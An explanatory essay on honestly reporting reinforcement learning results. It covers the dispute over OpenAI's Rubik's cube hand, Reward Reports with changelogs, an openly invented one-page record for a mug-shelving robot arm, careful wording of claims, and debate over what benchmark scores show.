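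Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called the blog post misleading. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that his main complaint was that the hand had not worked out how to solve the puzzle. He also objected to the low success rate, the special equipment and the lack of tests with other objects. Marcus considered the work impressive and proposed the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

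The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called such criticism "bad faith". Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, replied in more detail that the hand also worked without the sensors, though less well. When Marcus said that its success rate on the full task without them was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The paper reports no successes in ten such trials, which supports Marcus, although ten trials are too few to show that the true rate is zero.

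OpenAI had a reasonable defence against the charge of hiding things, since OpenAI's post gave the 60% and 20% success rates itself. But the headline used the word "solving", and the solver did the part of the job that most people associate with that word. The Washington Post's headline said that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own". Even Wiltz, who was explaining the dispute, wrote that OpenAI had taught an AI the rules and methods of solving a cube. An accurate summary need not be much longer:

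A robot hand trained in simulation completed a preset sequence of 26 quarter turns in two of ten trials when the cube had built-in sensors, and in none of ten when it relied on cameras alone. To solve a scrambled cube, the hand needs a conventional solver to work out the moves.

### Documents that change with the system

A methods section describes a finished experiment, but developers often keep changing a system after its release. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that its authors update as the system changes. The document's six sections cover basic details, the goal, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and future maintenance.

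Answering some of the questions would improve an ordinary paper. Developers have to explain how they chose the reward weights and list any measures they used for tuning but left out of the reward. They also have to name any "engineering tricks" that had a surprisingly strong effect, such as a fixed curriculum, and explain how far pre-release tests justify conclusions about the deployed system.

The main addition is a changelog. Suppose a company halves its delivery robot's penalty for bumping into things because customers complain that it is slow. The changelog would record the new reward, the date and the reason, while the original paper would still describe the old reward. Developers also decide in advance which events will trigger a review, such as a measure of safety falling below a set level.

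Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to improve from users' feedback. Its questions include how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its operation. A related policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expresses the hope that such documents will eventually contribute to certification for particular uses.

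Reward Reports are meant for overseeing systems in use, so they don't cover everything needed to judge a claim about ability. They don't require developers to report which changes were still in force during the test, how many seeds they used or how much human work went into the result.

### A one-page record

A shorter document can cover those points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, includes a checklist that starts with the claim the experiment tests and also covers the number of seeds and measures other than reward. The record below adds the history of the changes. The robot and its results are invented.

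| Entry | Mug-shelving robot |
|---|---|
| Target task | Using its own cameras, a robot arm picks up a mug from an empty counter and stands it on a shelf within 60 seconds |
| Success measure | The mug is upright on the shelf five seconds after release. The team fixed this measure before tuning |
| Training aids, off during the test | Simulation in place of a real arm; mug already in the gripper in 30% of episodes; episode ends if the mug falls; shaped reward |
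| Help still in force during the test | A script opens the gripper at the shelf. In half the tests, a tracking marker on the mug gives its position |
| Full reward | 10 for success; 1 for the first lift in each episode; potential-based shaping with Φ = 1 − distance from mug to shelf in metres, and Φ = 0 when an episode ends. No proof covers the lift bonus |
| Other settings | PPO; discount 0.99; time step 0.1 seconds; 200 million steps; episodes end on success, after a drop or after 60 seconds |
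| Discarded versions | 14 rewards, with two seeds each. With three of them, the arm hovered beside the shelf. The full log is public |
| Ablations, scored in simulation without aids | Full package 81%; no lift bonus 78%; no starts with the mug in the gripper 34%; neither 6% |
| Result under training conditions | 93% in simulation |
| Real arm, 20 mugs with digital copies in training | 74 of 100 attempts with the marker; 41 of 100 with cameras only |
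| Real arm, ten held-out mugs | 62 of 100 with the marker; 29 of 100 with cameras only (24 of 50 for wide mugs, 5 of 50 for narrow ones) |
| Seeds | Ten new seeds for every simulated result. The real arm ran one policy, the fifth best of the ten in simulation |
| Human effort | Eleven person-weeks: five on the simulator, three on the reward, two on the script and one on tests. A person reset the counter after every attempt |

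The record includes the number of training steps because changing it might change which algorithm performs best. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that algorithm rankings may not hold when the amount of data changes, and that this had led researchers to some wrong conclusions.

The number of seeds limits what the ablations can show. According to *What Broke & Why*, if the mug robot's scores have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across seeds, reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes 44 seeds per version. Ten seeds are therefore too few to establish that the lift bonus adds 3 points to the full package. But without the starts in the gripper, the bonus raises success from 6% to 34%, so it would be wrong to call it useless.

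Scoring wide and narrow mugs separately shows a weakness that the 29% average hides. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a similar pattern when training a language model on mathematics. The average score on 30 competition problems rose, but most of the gain came from problems the model could already sometimes solve. It barely improved on problems it had failed in all 32 attempts before training.

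The team should also release its code and the tests it ran on that code, since not everything fits on one page. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a programming error can change the experiment. For instance, if the program doesn't signal the end of an episode, the agent trains on a different task from the one in the record.

### The same result in five wordings

The table gives wordings for the five kinds of claim introduced at the start. The record supports the wordings in the second column, and each wording in the third column needs the further evidence listed beside it.

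| Claim | Supported now | Needs more evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered task | "In simulation, with its training aids, the policy shelved the mug in 93% of episodes" | "The policy would do as well in any simulator" | Tests in other simulators |
| Target task | "With cameras and a scripted release, the arm shelved familiar mugs in 41 of 100 attempts" | "The arm has learned the whole task" | A policy that also controls the release |
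| Unseen versions | "It shelved ten new mugs in 29 of 100 attempts, and rarely managed narrow ones" | "It can shelve any mug in any kitchen" | More mugs, and kitchens that nobody used for design |
| Training method | "The method produced this policy after eleven person-weeks of work on the task" | "The method can teach the arm new tasks without new design work" | Tasks unknown to the developers when they settled the method |
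| General ability | None | "The robot is good with its hands" | Many kinds of manipulation, with a record of the help and practice for each |

The word "can" could mislead readers in all five rows. It is literally true after a single success, but most readers will expect more reliable performance. Giving the number of successes and attempts in the same sentence avoids this problem. The team should also not report the 74% from the tests with markers as the main result, because the target task has no marker.

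Claims about what caused the success need their own wording. "Starting some episodes with the mug in the gripper raised success in simulation from 34% to 81%" fairly describes the ablation. "Our reward design made this possible" would overstate the evidence, because the agent reached 78% without the lift bonus and nobody tested it without the rest of the shaping.

### What benchmark results show

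Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about a training method from a good benchmark result. Eugene Vinitsky is a New York University professor who works on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars (Interconnects, *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*). In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that every paper about an algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, explicitly or implicitly. In his view, hardly anyone cares about a better Atari score for its own sake; readers hope the improvement will carry over to some other problem, which the paper usually does not name.

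He uses this to explain why PPO remains popular a decade after its invention. Better algorithms may exist, but researchers have no agreed way to turn benchmark scores into a ranking they trust. They therefore take the idea from a new paper, ignore its results and keep using PPO, which has already worked in games, robotics and language models. He argues that the few newer techniques that caught on were each part of an impressive practical success.

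Computer vision had a standard image collection that was interesting in itself and resembled many other problems people wanted to solve. Vinitsky doubts that researchers will find an equivalent for reinforcement learning. He proposes instead testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping the changes that improve on the previous best under an agreed ranking rule.

The obvious objection to wide testing is that it takes too much computation, since even 50 seeds can be too few for a reliable comparison on one task. Vinitsky proposes faster software such as PufferLib, which runs environments efficiently enough to make wide testing practical. He admits that the benchmarks may still not resemble the problem that matters, and that fast environments favour algorithms that need a lot of practice over those that use more computation on each experience.

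Testing on more environments doesn't have to mean more runs, since the same number can be spread more widely. Suppose the difference between two algorithms has a standard deviation of 10 points across environments and another 10 points across seeds within each environment. With 1,000 paired runs spread evenly over ten environments, the average difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Spreading the same runs over 100 environments reduces it to about 1.0. For a claim about a broad family of tasks, adding environments therefore improves the estimate more than adding seeds in existing ones, provided that the environments are a fair sample of the family.

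Adding more benchmarks helps less if they all reward the same narrow skill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that language models trained on a benchmark's training problems scored nearly as well as models trained directly on its test problems. They conclude that such benchmarks are inadequate for measuring progress, because a method that does well on familiar problems can barely score higher by generalising better.

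Castro thinks researchers put too much effort into demonstrating performance and too little into understanding how agents learn. The two proposals can support each other. A wide set of benchmarks can show that an algorithm often fails, and a controlled experiment can then show why. Knowing why helps researchers predict what the algorithm will do on the next problem.

Vinitsky is right about papers that present a general-purpose algorithm and test it on a few familiar games. Such papers should name the family of problems the algorithm is meant to solve, or limit the claim to those games. His claim about "every" algorithm paper is slightly too strong, because a team that deliberately specialises its algorithm for one machine makes no claim about others.

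Testing algorithms on many benchmarks doesn't show how much shaping work each one needs if developers have already shaped every environment. To show that an algorithm needs less of this work, researchers would have to include unshaped environments, or give each algorithm the same shaping budget and report how much of it they used for each.
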